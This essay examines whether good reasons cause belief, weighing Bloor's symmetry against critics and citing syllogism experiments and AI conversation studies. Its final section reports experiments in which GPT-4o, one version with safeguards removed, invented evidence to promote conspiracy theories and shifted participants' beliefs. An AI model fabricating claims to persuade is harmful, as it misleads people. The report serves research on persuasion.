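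It is also unclear where Ben belongs in Freedman's scheme. He is as committed to valid inference as Ana, and he thought he was inferring validly. If the distinctive cause is commitment to a norm, Ben's belief has that cause too. If the cause is success in following the norm, Freedman needs a further argument that success and failure are different types of cause. Her argument works for the comparison between Ana and Cy, but it leaves the comparison between Ana and Ben open.

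Freedman may also exaggerate when she calls the broad classification empty. She recognises that anyone who calls all reasons social is at least denying that any come from outside human society. She thinks this was worth emphasising in the 1970s, when Barnes and Bloor were arguing against Lakatos and Laudan, but no longer is. Still, the broad classification is of little use to a historian who wants to know why Ana and Cy came to their beliefs.

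Freedman wants a finer classification of causes in place of symmetry, but she does not supply one. She thinks that rational beliefs need causal explanations as much as any others, and that norms are usually only one cause among several, so she is not returning to Laudan's view. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* suggests a way to keep a broad type of explanation alongside the finer ones. We need a common type of explanation before we can compare rational beliefs with irrational ones, but we still have to distinguish good from bad within that type.

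### Being rational and being accepted as rational

Freedman accepts relativism and rejects symmetry. Lewens rejects relativism but accepts strong forms of symmetry, which he can do because he is an externalist about knowledge. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Externalists of Lewens's kind hold that a belief is justified if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs, even if the believer can't tell that it does.

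Kusch describes one of Lewens's examples. Two people have equally good eyesight. One looks into an ordinary cubic room and the other into an Ames room, which is trapezoid but looks ordinary from the right position. Each believes the room is ordinary. The first belief is true and justified, while the second is false and unjustified. This difference lies in the rooms, and a neurologist would explain both beliefs in the same way.

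Testimony can work similarly, because believing what people tell you is reliable only if enough of the people around you tell the truth. If Ana moved to a county whose newspaper made up its local history, her habit of trusting newspapers would start to give her unjustified beliefs, even though nothing in her had changed. So the right norms for her may depend on where she lives. Lewens thinks this lets a realist accept much of the strong programme's account of variation between communities.

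These examples show that a justified belief and an unjustified one can have the same type of cause, but not that Ana's belief and Cy's do. Both people looking into the rooms met their own standards, and Cy did not meet his. An externalist would presumably also say that believing what flatters you is a different process from drawing an inference, and a less reliable one. He needs some such distinction because he can't say whether a process is reliable until he has specified it. So externalism supports symmetry when the difference between two believers lies in their surroundings, but counts against the same-cause claim when it lies in the believers themselves.

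Lewens also uses externalism to reject Barnes and Bloor's claim that to be rational is only to be locally accepted as rational. The readers of the invented local history might all agree that their newspaper was a good source, but they would be wrong. Lewens suspects that Barnes and Bloor overlooked this possibility because they were relying on internalism.

Kusch answers that reliability is not a natural fact, because someone has to choose the area over which to measure it. In his example, Jones takes a good look from a distance and mistakes a barn façade for a barn. Jones's county has ten barns and one façade, so identifying barns this way is right about ten times in eleven. The surrounding province has ten barns and ninety façades, so there the method is right one time in ten. In the state as a whole, barns outnumber façades again, and the method is usually right.

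This shows that we can't call a method reliable without saying where, but not that people's acceptance makes a method reliable. Once we have chosen the province, Jones's method is right one time in ten, even if everyone there trusts it. That seems to be all Lewens needs to distinguish being rational from being accepted as rational. Kusch could reply that no choice of area is the correct one, but that would make reliability relative to an area, not to local opinion. Some choices also suit a purpose better than others, since the façades elsewhere don't matter to Jones if he never leaves the county.

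At the end of his paper, Kusch describes a milder relativism, on which something is a reason only in a context that gives it a point, though it may still come to be accepted everywhere. Lewens could agree with that.

In *Realism, Reliabilism, and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge*, Kochan (2008) agrees with Lewens that realists and the strong programme can find common ground in reliabilism. But he accuses Lewens of assuming that reliabilism conflicts with symmetry, and traces the mistake to the idea that a reliabilist must be a naturalist. The accusation is surprising, since Lewens endorses strong forms of symmetry. Kochan may mean a version of symmetry that includes Barnes and Bloor's view of rationality, which Lewens rejects. Kusch agrees with Kochan that conventions matter to judgments of reliability, but thinks he goes too far in holding that all facts have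 partly social causes.

### Near and remote causes

Reasons may also be more immediate causes of a belief than social causes are. The immediate cause of Ana's belief was her reading of the article. Answering Bloor's question of why the article gave her a reason means looking at earlier causes, such as the parents and teachers who taught her to trust newspapers and to accept inferences of that form.

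A critic of symmetry can accept all this. According to Kusch, Lewens expects social causes to be remote more often than near, and thinks a remote role still gives sociologists of knowledge something to study. The two explanations need not compete. A door can open both because the key fitted and because a locksmith had cut the key well. The locksmith helped to open the door by giving the key its shape. Similarly, Ana's schooling helped to produce her belief by making her someone a good argument could convince.

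Explaining a near cause does not explain it away. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* describes a hypothetical country with far less crime than its neighbours. Sociologists would try to find out why, rather than insist that the country was nothing special. They could likewise explain how scientists came to have good standards without denying that the standards are good or that scientists follow them.

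This suggests why each side can think the other is obviously wrong. Ana, Ben and Cy all have upbringings that help to explain their beliefs, and those explanations look alike. But what happened as Cy read differs from what happened as Ana and Ben read. A sociologist interested in upbringing and a philosopher interested in the moment of conviction could therefore both be right. Still, we also need the article to explain why Ana thinks the Mill Bridge rests on timber rather than stone, because the same schooling lies behind hundreds of her beliefs.

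The explanations do compete when someone offers a social factor as the near cause. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that a detector he had built had found gravitational waves. Other physicists failed to repeat the result, and by 1975 they agreed that something had been wrong with his experiment. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* discusses a study of this episode by the sociologist Harry Collins. He argued that the failed attempts could not settle the matter, because physicists had to know whether there were waves to find before they could tell whether a detector worked, and they needed a working detector to know that. Collins interviewed the physicists and found that their judgments also depended on such things as an experimenter's personality, his nationality and whether he ran a large laboratory.

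Allan Franklin replied that the scientific reasons were enough. Weber had blamed the failures on his critics' use of a different algorithm, but some of them tried his kind of algorithm and still found nothing. Weber also admitted an error in his data analysis. Collins and Franklin do disagree here. If Franklin is right, physicists would have rejected the result even if Weber had run a huge laboratory and everyone had admired him, and Collins's evidence gives some reason to doubt that.

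Collins answered that he had never called the physicists unreasonable, and that reasonableness is a social category. Franklin could accept this as a claim about where standards of reasonableness come from and still hold that the failed replications and the error were enough to persuade physicists who had those standards. The two still disagree only because Collins also insists that the scientific reasons were insufficient.

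Sometimes the evidence cannot explain a difference in belief because both sides have it. Kusch revises Lewens's story about Bigfoot to make this point. In his version, set around 1900, Jim and John have both searched the region without seeing the creature. Jim finds some droppings and attributes them to Bigfoot. John examines them too and attributes them to something else. Even if Bigfoot left them, this doesn't explain why only Jim believes in him. Kusch thinks Millikan and Ehrenhaft were in the same position, since they shared their data and even recalculated each other's results. He looks to their background beliefs and research traditions to explain why they disagreed. Such explanations are compatible with the droppings and the data being among the causes of belief, but they would compete with the suggestion that one man in each pair simply reasoned better from the same evidence.

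A remote cause can also compete with a reason by producing the belief without it. Suppose Ana's school made every pupil recite that the Mill Bridge rests on timber piles, and she has never doubted it since. She reads the article and agrees with every step of its argument, but she would still have believed in timber if it had argued just as well for stone. In that case her schooling explains her belief and the article does not. If the school had instead taught her to follow arguments, a good argument for stone would have convinced her of stone. Both would be explanations by training, so a historian who traced Ana's belief to her school would still have to find out what she learned there.

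## Whether an argument's soundness helps to cause belief

If Ana's school taught her to tell good arguments from bad ones, then the quality of the argument she read about the Mill Bridge seems to have helped cause her belief. Barnes and Bloor can reject this and still agree that her grasp of the premises helped to cause it. Ben also thought his argument about the Ferry Bridge was good, and it convinced him just as thoroughly. Perhaps a reader's belief is affected only by her approval of an argument, and not by whether the argument is actually good.

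### Being good and being found good

Once a reader accepts an argument's premises and thinks that the conclusion follows, she will normally accept the conclusion, whether or not it actually follows. A psychologist who knew that Ana approved of her argument could predict her belief without checking the logic.

But the same is true of any cause that works through a later one. A smoke alarm sounds when a current passes through its circuit, and someone who knew about the current could predict the noise without knowing whether there was smoke. If smoke started the current, the smoke still caused the noise. Likewise, the validity of Ana's argument may have helped to cause her belief by helping to make her approve of the argument. It need not also have influenced her in a way that bypassed her judgment. So the question is whether people find arguments good partly because they are good.

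One might also doubt that validity could cause anything. Whether an argument is valid depends on what is possible, and facts about possible cases do not act on anyone's brain as light does. This doubt resembles the objection that the content of a reason is as causally idle as the message on a thrown stone, but it goes further, because Ana's thoughts at least occur in her, while her argument would have been valid even if she had never been born.

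### From reasons to good reasons

In 1990, Robert Nola began to argue against the strong programme on the ground that reasons are causes. Bloor's first tenet requires sociologists to look for causes. If a scientist's reasons can cause his belief, a historian can meet that requirement by citing them, without mentioning anything social. In Nola's view, the programme's advocates set up a false opposition between philosophers' rational models and their own causal models. He accepts that good reasons explain only some beliefs, and holds that historians can appeal to principles of logic and method when they explain those. He thinks we would need something like an epidemiological survey to find out how common such beliefs are. J. R. Brown also defended explanation by reasons in *The Rational and the Social* (1989).

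Nola's 1991 paper is titled "Ordinary Human Inference as Refutation of the Strong Programme". Ordinary inference refutes the view that only social causes produce belief, but Barnes and Bloor accept reasons as causes, a position that, according to Freedman, they call "nativism". Ordinary inference also doesn't show that good reasons have a causal power that bad ones lack, because Ben's inference was as ordinary as Ana's. To show that, Nola needs the principles of logic to play some part in causing belief.

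A principle of logic might help to cause a belief because someone accepts the principle. Freedman's list of local norms includes the principle that if we accept a proposition, and accept that it entails a second, we ought to accept the second. But Ana and Ben both accept that norm. The argument's merits contribute something of their own only if it also matters that Ana's conclusion actually followed.

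*Fear of Knowledge* (Boghossian 2007) has a chapter on epistemic reasons and the explanation of belief. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Boghossian contrasts social constructivism with what he calls the "Classical Picture of Knowledge". On this picture, the world is largely independent of our beliefs about it, and whether information justifies a belief does not depend on any society. The picture also includes the claim that, in the right circumstances, the evidence we have encountered can explain our beliefs by itself.

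One could accept the claim about justification and reject the claim about explanation. Ana's premises might support her conclusion regardless of what any society thought, and yet this support might have no influence on anyone. Whether her evidence alone explains her belief also depends on what counts as part of the circumstances. Ana needed to know English, trust the newspaper and be able to draw a simple inference. If these are circumstances, her evidence alone explains her belief in the way that a lit match alone explains a fire in a dry barn. Bloor could accept this and say that he wants to explain the circumstances, such as why Ana trusted the newspaper. To show that the quality of the evidence matters, Boghossian would have to add that worse evidence would not have convinced her in the same circumstances.

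### Wedgwood on rational dispositions

In *The normative force of reasoning*, Wedgwood (2006) argues that the merits of reasoning do have effects. He holds that reasoning is a causal process in which one mental event, such as considering an argument's premises, causes another, such as accepting its conclusion. As with Davidson's climber, the first event can cause the second in the wrong way. Reading about old bridges might make Ana so anxious that she believes every worrying thing she can think of about the Mill Bridge, including that it rests on old timber. Wedgwood's solution requires certain normative facts to be causes, perhaps including the fact that it is rational to draw this conclusion from these premises. He argues that a naturalist about the mind can accept this.

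In a later paper, *Normativism defended*, Wedgwood (2007) connects rationality with what it takes to have a concept. On his view, a person has a concept only if she is disposed to conform to some basic rational requirements, for instance by accepting certain fundamental inferences. Someone who was never inclined to infer anything about a particular bridge from a claim about every bridge would not understand the word "every". But a disposition does not always show itself. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but it won't if the water already holds as much salt as it can. Wedgwood thinks that when people reason irrationally, either something has interfered with their disposition or conditions are abnormal.

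If this is right, the explanations of Ana's and Ben's beliefs have different structures. Ana did what anyone with her concepts is disposed to do, while haste or inattention interfered with Ben. Newton-Smith compared Lakatos's approach with Newton's mechanics, in which steady motion needs no force to explain it. Wedgwood's account is a little like this, but it gives rational belief a cause too, since a disposition to form a belief helps to cause that belief.

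The danger is that we will blame interference whenever someone reasons badly. Wedgwood says that evidence of human irrationality does not undermine his account, because the laws about these dispositions hold only when other things are equal. That is a reasonable reply for a few mistakes. But if Ben thought about his article for an hour in a quiet room and still saw nothing wrong with it, we might suspect that he is disposed to accept arguments of that form. To avoid this conclusion, Wedgwood would have to identify what interfered and show that people reason better without it.

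It is also unclear whether the normative fact adds anything to the logical one. Calling an inference "rational" evaluates it, but calling it "valid" can simply describe it. Someone might therefore say that the validity of Ana's argument explains everything that the rationality of her inference was supposed to explain. Validity and rationality occur together in an inference as simple as hers, so it is hard to see what could settle the matter. A critic of Bloor doesn't have to settle it, because she can cite validity in an explanation without evaluating anyone's reasoning.

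### Slezak and the BACON programs

In 1989 Peter Slezak claimed to have refuted the strong programme empirically. His evidence was BACON, a series of computer programs that found numerical laws in tables of data. Thagard's *Computerized Creativity*, a review of a book about BACON and related programs, reports that they had recovered laws associated with Boyle, Ohm, Kepler, Coulomb, Snell, Black and Joule.

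Kepler's third law shows how this worked. BACON compared columns of numbers. If the numbers in two columns rose together, it divided one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. It repeated this with the new columns until it found one that stayed constant. The table applies the method to three planets, using modern figures. *D* is a planet's distance from the sun as a multiple of the earth's, and *P* is the time it takes to orbit the sun, in years.

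| | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.387 | 1 | 5.203 |
| *P* | 0.241 | 1 | 11.862 |
| *D*/*P* | 1.61 | 1 | 0.44 |
| *D*²/*P* | 0.62 | 1 | 2.28 |
| *D*³/*P*² | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides *D* by *P*. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two to get *D*²/*P*. This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those to get *D*³/*P*². The values of *D*³/*P*², in the last row, are constant, as Kepler's third law states.

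A computer has no class interests or colleagues to please, so Slezak inferred that social causes are not needed to get from data to a law. Today's AI systems can write mathematical proofs, some of which a computer can check. But the older BACON may still suit Slezak's argument better, because developers train the newer systems on what people have written.

The sociologist Collins (1989) joined the debate in the same issue of the journal with *Computers and the sociology of scientific knowledge*. An obvious reply to Slezak is that the people who ran BACON already knew Kepler's law. They decided to include distance and period in the table and leave out the planets' colours, and someone had to decide how much a column could vary and still count as constant. Their training and the traditions of astronomy guided these decisions, so the machine was subject to social influence even though it worked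 alone.

A sociologist can also reply that BACON produced no knowledge. In a passage Freedman quotes, Bloor reserves the word "knowledge" for what a community endorses, and no community endorses a result merely because a computer printed it. This reply is less satisfying because it depends on a definition. Slezak could instead ask about the step from the data to the formula, whether or not the result counts as knowledge.

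His example does help with the question about merit. BACON never judged its method to be good, but it mattered that the method was good. If the programmers had swapped the two rules, the program would have multiplied *D* by *P*, found that the product also rose, and kept producing larger numbers. So a procedure's merits can affect its results even when the person or program following it has no opinion of those merits. The programmers did think the rules were good, and chose them for that reason. The merits of a rule that Ana learned at school might likewise affect her beliefs, even if only her teachers thought about why the rule works.

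### Bloor's replies

Slezak also objected to what he took to be Bloor's psychology. *Bloor's bluff* (Slezak 1991) compares the strong programme with B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which explained what people do by the stimuli that act on them. If outside social conditions determine what scientists believe, their reasoning seems to contribute little. Cognitive scientists, by contrast, explain belief by internal states such as images, rules and representations. Slezak reports that Bloor treated such explanations as a disease, "psychologism".

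In his 1991 afterword, Bloor answered that knowledge always has a social component, but not only a social one. The social component need not set off every change of belief, since it can be a background condition. *The social construction of social constructionism*, also by Slezak, treats this as a retreat that makes the strong programme look compatible with cognitive science. It may not be much of a retreat, because the tenet of causality already allowed for other causes, and in the book's opening chapter Bloor expected sociologists to hand some of their material over to psychologists. He denied only that the special nature of rationality, validity or truth puts any knowledge beyond the sociologist's reach. Still, if social causes can be background conditions for a belief that Ana reaches by reasoning, Bloor has left room for the validity of her argument to make a difference.

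Bloor replied to Nola in 1992, treating ordinary human inference as, in the words of his title, "material for the sociology of knowledge". This fits his view that scientific knowledge requires more than our natural capacities for reasoning. People are naturally inclined to draw some inferences that logicians accept and some that they reject. Ben's inference came as naturally to him as Ana's did to her. Bloor can say that if both inclinations are natural, it takes a community to make one of them the standard by which the other is a mistake.

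A community has to teach its members which inferences to trust, but it may have had a reason to prefer Ana's kind. People who infer as Ben did will sometimes go from true premises to a false conclusion, and they may find this out when they dig under a bridge. This never happens to people who infer as Ana did. The difference does not depend on what the community thinks of the two inferences, and it could help explain which of them the community came to teach.

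In the 1991 edition Bloor also appealed to Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. A reader who follows a proof often feels compelled to accept its conclusion. On Bloor's interpretation, this compulsion comes from the pressure of a shared practice.

### Brewer on compulsion by reason

Brewer (1995), in *Mental Causation*, gives a different account of this compulsion. He describes a woman who knows there are five boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that her next belief, whatever it is about, will make her believe there are twelve children in the room. She sees seven girls there, and so comes to believe there are twelve children. Her beliefs about the boys and girls support this conclusion and helped to cause it, but she has no idea why it is right.

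Brewer thinks that she would be no better off with a benevolent hypnotist who was always there and reliably gave her true beliefs. Each belief would still come to her as a hunch. Someone who really follows an argument partly understands why its conclusion must be true, and this understanding helps move her to accept it.

It's hard to say what the understanding consists in. Brewer argues that it can't be consulting a general rule. The reader would have to know how to apply the rule, and if she needed a second rule for that, she would need a third to apply the second. Her training doesn't pick out a single rule either. The sums she has done fit addition, but they also fit an operation that differs from addition only for one pair of large numbers she has never met. Finitists rely on the same kind of case.

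But Brewer also rejects the view that a community can supply what is missing. He argues that if one person is blindly inclined to go on in a certain way, surrounding her with people who have the same inclination doesn't give her any understanding. He accepts that in practice other people probably do a great deal to develop a person's understanding. His argument seems a good reply to Bloor's account of compulsion. A crowd may make Ana confident that she has added correctly, but she could be confident and still not see why the answer is right.

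Brewer's requirement is more plausible for knowledge than for belief. The woman with the benevolent hypnotist may not know how many children there are, but she has a belief about it. Since this hypnotist always gives her the correct sum, facts about addition help to explain which belief she has. The merits of an inference might therefore help to cause a person's belief even if she doesn't understand them. Brewer's account does not explain how such facts can influence belief.

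### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed an answer in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Suppose someone boils water in a sealed flask and the flask cracks. A particular molecule hit the glass at a weak point and broke the first bond. We would normally say that the flask cracked because the water was so hot, although the temperature itself did not break the bond. If that molecule had been elsewhere, another would have done the same, so Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programmed for" the crack. A higher-level property programs for an effect when its presence ensures that some lower-level cause will produce that effect.

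An argument's validity may explain why people agree about it even when they check it in different ways. Suppose ten people read Ana's article and check its argument. One tries to imagine an old bridge in the county that rests on stone, even though every old bridge there rests on timber. Another draws a circle for the old bridges inside a larger circle for the bridges on timber. A third asks her sister, who is a lawyer. A neurologist would describe a different process in each person's brain. But because the argument is valid, none of them will find a counterexample if they check it correctly. This is why they all reach the same verdict, and why they would have reached it by other methods too.

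So validity can explain belief without acting on anyone's brain. But it ensures only that a competent check will find nothing wrong, so it does not explain the belief of a reader who trusts the article because it is in the newspaper and never checks it. Validity is also more useful for explaining why a belief lasts than why it began. Ana may have accepted the argument at first for no better reason than Ben did. If they both keep discussing bridges with sceptical friends, she will probably keep her belief and he will probably lose his, and validity will be part of the explanation.

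Sociologists can use program explanation as well. A rising middle class with an interest in phrenology might come to accept it by many routes. Some people would hear a flattering lecture and others would want to please an employer. If the interest made it likely that most of them would find some such route, it would explain the doctrine's success much as temperature explains the crack. Program explanation therefore doesn't favour either side. Pettit (1988) aimed for the combination named in his title, *The Strong Sociology of Knowledge without Relativism*. Program explanation seems to suit that aim, since someone can let both class interests and validity explain belief without saying that an argument is valid only because people accept it.

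### Changing the argument and nothing else

Program explanation shows how validity could make a difference, but we also need a way to test whether it does. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) contains a suitable test. Roughly, one thing is a cause of another if we could change the second by intervening on the first, without the intervention affecting the second by any other route. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one on, so the barometer is not a cause of storms.

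We can't intervene to make Ana's argument invalid, because a valid argument is necessarily valid. But we can change which argument a reader sees while keeping the rest of the text as similar as possible.

Here is an invented example. In a certain valley, all the bridges from before 1930 rest on timber piles and none of the later ones do. A researcher finds 400 people who know nothing about the valley, and asks them how confident they are, on a scale from 0 to 100, that its Hill Bridge rests on timber piles. She then divides them at random into two equal groups. One group reads this:

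> Every bridge built in the valley before 1930 rests on timber piles. The Hill Bridge was built in 1912. So it rests on timber piles.

The other group reads this:

> Every bridge in the valley that rests on timber piles dates from before 1930. The Hill Bridge dates from 1912. So it rests on timber piles.

Both arguments have the same conclusion, and all their premises are true, but only the first is valid. The second has a hidden gap, because its premises don't rule out that some of the old bridges rest on stone.

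Suppose the valid argument raises average confidence by 12 points and the look-alike raises it by 4. Then 8 of the 12 points are due to validity, and the other 4 are due to what the texts have in common, such as their confident tone. If both texts instead raise confidence by 12 points, validity explains none of the increase. It would then be wrong to say that the first group came to believe the conclusion because the argument was valid, even though it was valid.

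The 4 points need not come from bad reasoning, because the second text gives some evidence for its conclusion. Only old bridges rest on timber, so learning that the Hill Bridge is old should make us somewhat more confident that it rests on timber. The experiment compares conclusive support with weak support, and a text whose premises were irrelevant to its conclusion might have been less persuasive.

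The 8-point difference is also an average, so it doesn't show whether validity explains Ana's belief. Everyone might respond a little to validity, or some readers might respond strongly and others not at all. Suppose that two thirds of each group are careful readers, who gain 12 points from the valid argument and nothing from the other, and one third are careless readers, who gain 12 points from either. The averages would again be 12 and 4, but validity would explain all of a careful reader's change of mind and none of a careless reader's. To find out whether it explains Ana's, we would need to know which kind of reader she is, perhaps by giving her several arguments with gaps in them.

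The second text might persuade fewer people simply because it is harder to read. The researcher could test this by using many pairs of arguments, on different subjects and with the words in different orders. If the valid ones still persuaded more people, wording would be an unlikely explanation. Psychologists have run experiments of this general form. She could also ask her readers how good they thought the reasoning was. If readers who rated the two texts equally were also equally persuaded by them, validity would seem to work entirely by making readers approve of the argument. It would still be a cause, as with the smoke and the current.

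The same test separates Brewer's two hypnotists. If the woman had seen eight girls instead of seven, the first hypnotist would still have made her believe that there were twelve children, while the benevolent one would have made her believe that there were thirteen. Her belief depends on what five and seven add up to only in the second case. But she understands the sum no better in that case, so a reader's sensitivity to validity does not show that the reader has the understanding Brewer requires.

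A difference of 8 points would make more trouble for Bloor's same-cause claim than for his methodological symmetry. The researcher has to judge which of her texts is valid, so she can't keep all such judgments out of her explanation, which is what Barnes wanted. But Bloor's methodological symmetry lets her use theories that imply an evaluation, and she considered the same possible causes for both groups without deciding the result in advance. The same-cause claim is harder to defend because the first argument's validity helped to convince a careful reader, while the second argument's invalidity was at most an obstacle that a convinced reader failed to notice. Bloor could reply that both readers used the same capacity for inference, and that one of them used it badly. As with Ana and Ben, that reply is available as long as we sort causes broadly.

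If both texts had raised confidence by 12 points, validity might still have mattered earlier on. A newspaper's readers might believe any argument it prints, while its editor spots most of the gaps in arguments and rejects the articles that contain them. Most of the arguments that convince the readers would then be valid, even though only the editor responds to validity. A sociologist could discover this by studying how the newspaper chooses its articles, but not by studying only its readers.

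### Validity and true premises

Soundness also requires true premises, which are usually much harder for a reader to check than validity. Ana can work out whether her argument is valid just by thinking about it. To find out whether every bridge in the county from before 1930 rests on timber piles, she would have to inspect them all or find records she trusted. But few people can check the validity of a long mathematical proof.

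Whether truth passes Woodward's test depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose the Mill Bridge really dates from 1950 and the reporter misread the records. If he printed the same words, Ana would have the same belief. With the text held fixed, the truth of the premise makes no difference to her belief, because she has access to it only through the text.

Suppose instead that the reporter is careful. If the bridge had dated from 1950, he would have discovered this and said so, and Ana would have suspended judgment about the piles. So here the truth about the bridge does help to cause her belief, through the builders' records and the reporter's work. It would not have done so if the clerk who kept the records had been lazy or the reporter dishonest.

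This gives the sociologist a larger role in explaining why Ana accepts her premises than in explaining why she draws her conclusion from them. Two groups might be equally good at following arguments and still reach opposite conclusions because they trust different newspapers. An experimenter who varied only the validity of what they read might find the same 8 points in both groups without learning why they disagree. She would have to find out how each group came to trust its newspaper, and whether either paper would have printed something else if the facts had been different.

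## Experiments that vary the argument or the evidence

The Hill Bridge experiment was invented, but psychologists have run real ones in which some arguments are valid and others only seem valid. More recently, researchers have had AI systems argue with thousands of people, and have varied how much evidence the AI offered, how accurate it was and which side it supported. Because participants are assigned arguments at random, a difference between the groups shows that the arguments changed people's minds. To show that truth or validity mattered, the experimenters must have varied that too.

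### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) varied both the validity of an argument and how believable its conclusion was. They used syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion about three categories. Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Everyone believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow, because both premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. The researchers swapped "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises so that the believable conclusion followed and the unbelievable one didn't.

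In the first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged four arguments, one of each kind and each on a different subject. Each argument appeared in a short article, and the students had to say whether the conclusion necessarily followed if everything in the article was true. The second experiment, with 64 students, tested whether the articles or the request to explain one's answer had affected the results, and found no sign that they had. The third, with 32 students, put more stress on the instruction to accept only what followed. The table gives the percentage of arguments of each kind that students accepted.

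| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Effect of validity | 19 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| Effect of believability | 65 | 38.5 | 49.5 |

The effect of validity is the average for the two valid kinds minus the average for the two invalid kinds. In the first experiment this is 69 minus 50, or 19 points. The effect of believability, calculated the same way from believable and unbelievable conclusions, is 92 minus 27, or 65 points.

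Validity affected acceptance in every experiment, but believability affected it more. Validity also mattered more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the second experiment, it raised acceptance by 49 points for unbelievable conclusions and by 20 for believable ones. In the first, it had no effect on acceptance of believable conclusions.

One explanation is that people check an argument only if they find its conclusion unbelievable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a later meta-analysis, calls this "selective scrutiny". But when Evans and colleagues had students think aloud, those who began with the conclusion were only slightly more likely to go on to the premises when the conclusion was unbelievable. The researchers thought it more likely that logic and belief competed throughout. Perhaps a student who sees that the premises don't settle whether the conclusion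 is true feels free to judge it by what she already believes.

A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so students might also have rejected such arguments because the premises were unbelievable. For example, *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, which uses the same design, includes the argument that some wolves have long forelimbs, every animal with long forelimbs flies, and therefore some wolves fly. Evans and colleagues doubted that unbelievable premises explained much, because students who reasoned from the premises to a valid but unbelievable conclusion accepted it 70% of the time.

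Differences in the content of the conclusions can also mislead an experimenter. Some psychologists had found that people liked the conclusions of valid syllogisms more than those of invalid ones, and had taken this as a sign of intuitive logic. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* reports that the effect recurred with the original materials but disappeared when the experimenters assigned conclusions to valid and invalid syllogisms at random. People had probably been responding to the content of the conclusions. That can't explain the Plymouth results, because the same conclusions appeared in both valid and invalid arguments there.

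In the third experiment, each student saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second, and of the 16 who rejected the first, 8 accepted the second. So the students don't seem to divide into careful and careless readers. The same student might follow the logic once and her prior beliefs the next time, so testing Ana on a few other arguments might not reveal why she accepted this one.

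The students judged whether a conclusion followed, not whether they believed it, so a student could accept the argument about cigarettes as valid and still think that all cigarettes are addictive. The experiments therefore show that an argument's validity helps make people approve of it, at least when British students are told to look for validity. They do not show how often that approval changes what people believe.

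### Taking the evidence out of a conversation

Some experiments test belief itself using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo discussed the theory with them and offered evidence against it that addressed their own reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. In experiments of this kind, the comparison group talks to the AI about something unrelated, and their belief hardly changes.

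Many psychologists had thought that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet psychological needs, and that counterevidence would therefore do little. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, told Science News that the needs remain even when the belief weakens (*Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*). He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards. A person who started at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and lost a fifth of that belief would end at 64. Evidence was thus one cause of how strongly people believed, but the experiment does not show what caused the belief that remained.

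People might have responded to something other than the evidence, such as the AI's patience or air of authority. The same three researchers tested this in *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI wanted to change their minds, when they asked people to treat the conversation as a debate, and when the AI kept its answers short or gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when they told the AI to persuade people without using counterevidence.

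The effect also does not depend on people knowing that they are talking to a machine. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations still reduced belief when the AI was presented as a human expert. But facts may change belief less when they are not chosen to address a person's own reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans that began within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some people in the comparison group talked to an AI about another subject, and others read a fact sheet about the shooting. Those who discussed their theory with the AI ended up believing it 0.38 standard deviations less than the comparison group did.

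These results make it hard to deny that reasons cause changes of belief. Davidson's opponents, who could say that the evidence only justified the change, would have to explain why people stopped changing their minds when the researchers removed the evidence. An AI that made up convincing facts might have done just as well. *Just the facts* does not test this, because the researchers removed evidence rather than replacing it with bad evidence.

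### The same AI on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did test it. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for the theory or against it. In all but the third study, they allowed the AI to invent evidence for either side. The table shows how far belief moved in the first three studies.

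| Study | AI | People | Change when AI argued for | Change when AI argued against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so the AI usually led people towards the truth when it argued against a theory and away from it when it argued for one. In the first two studies, the average change in belief did not clearly differ between the two conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the first study runs from 1 point in favour of arguing against the theories to 4 points in favour of arguing for them, so either side could have a small advantage.

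People did not seem to notice which side had worse evidence. In the first study, 26.5% of the AI's checkable claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of those against. Yet participants rated the arguments for the theories slightly higher, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8. They were like Ana when she reads a careless reporter's false date for the Mill Bridge.

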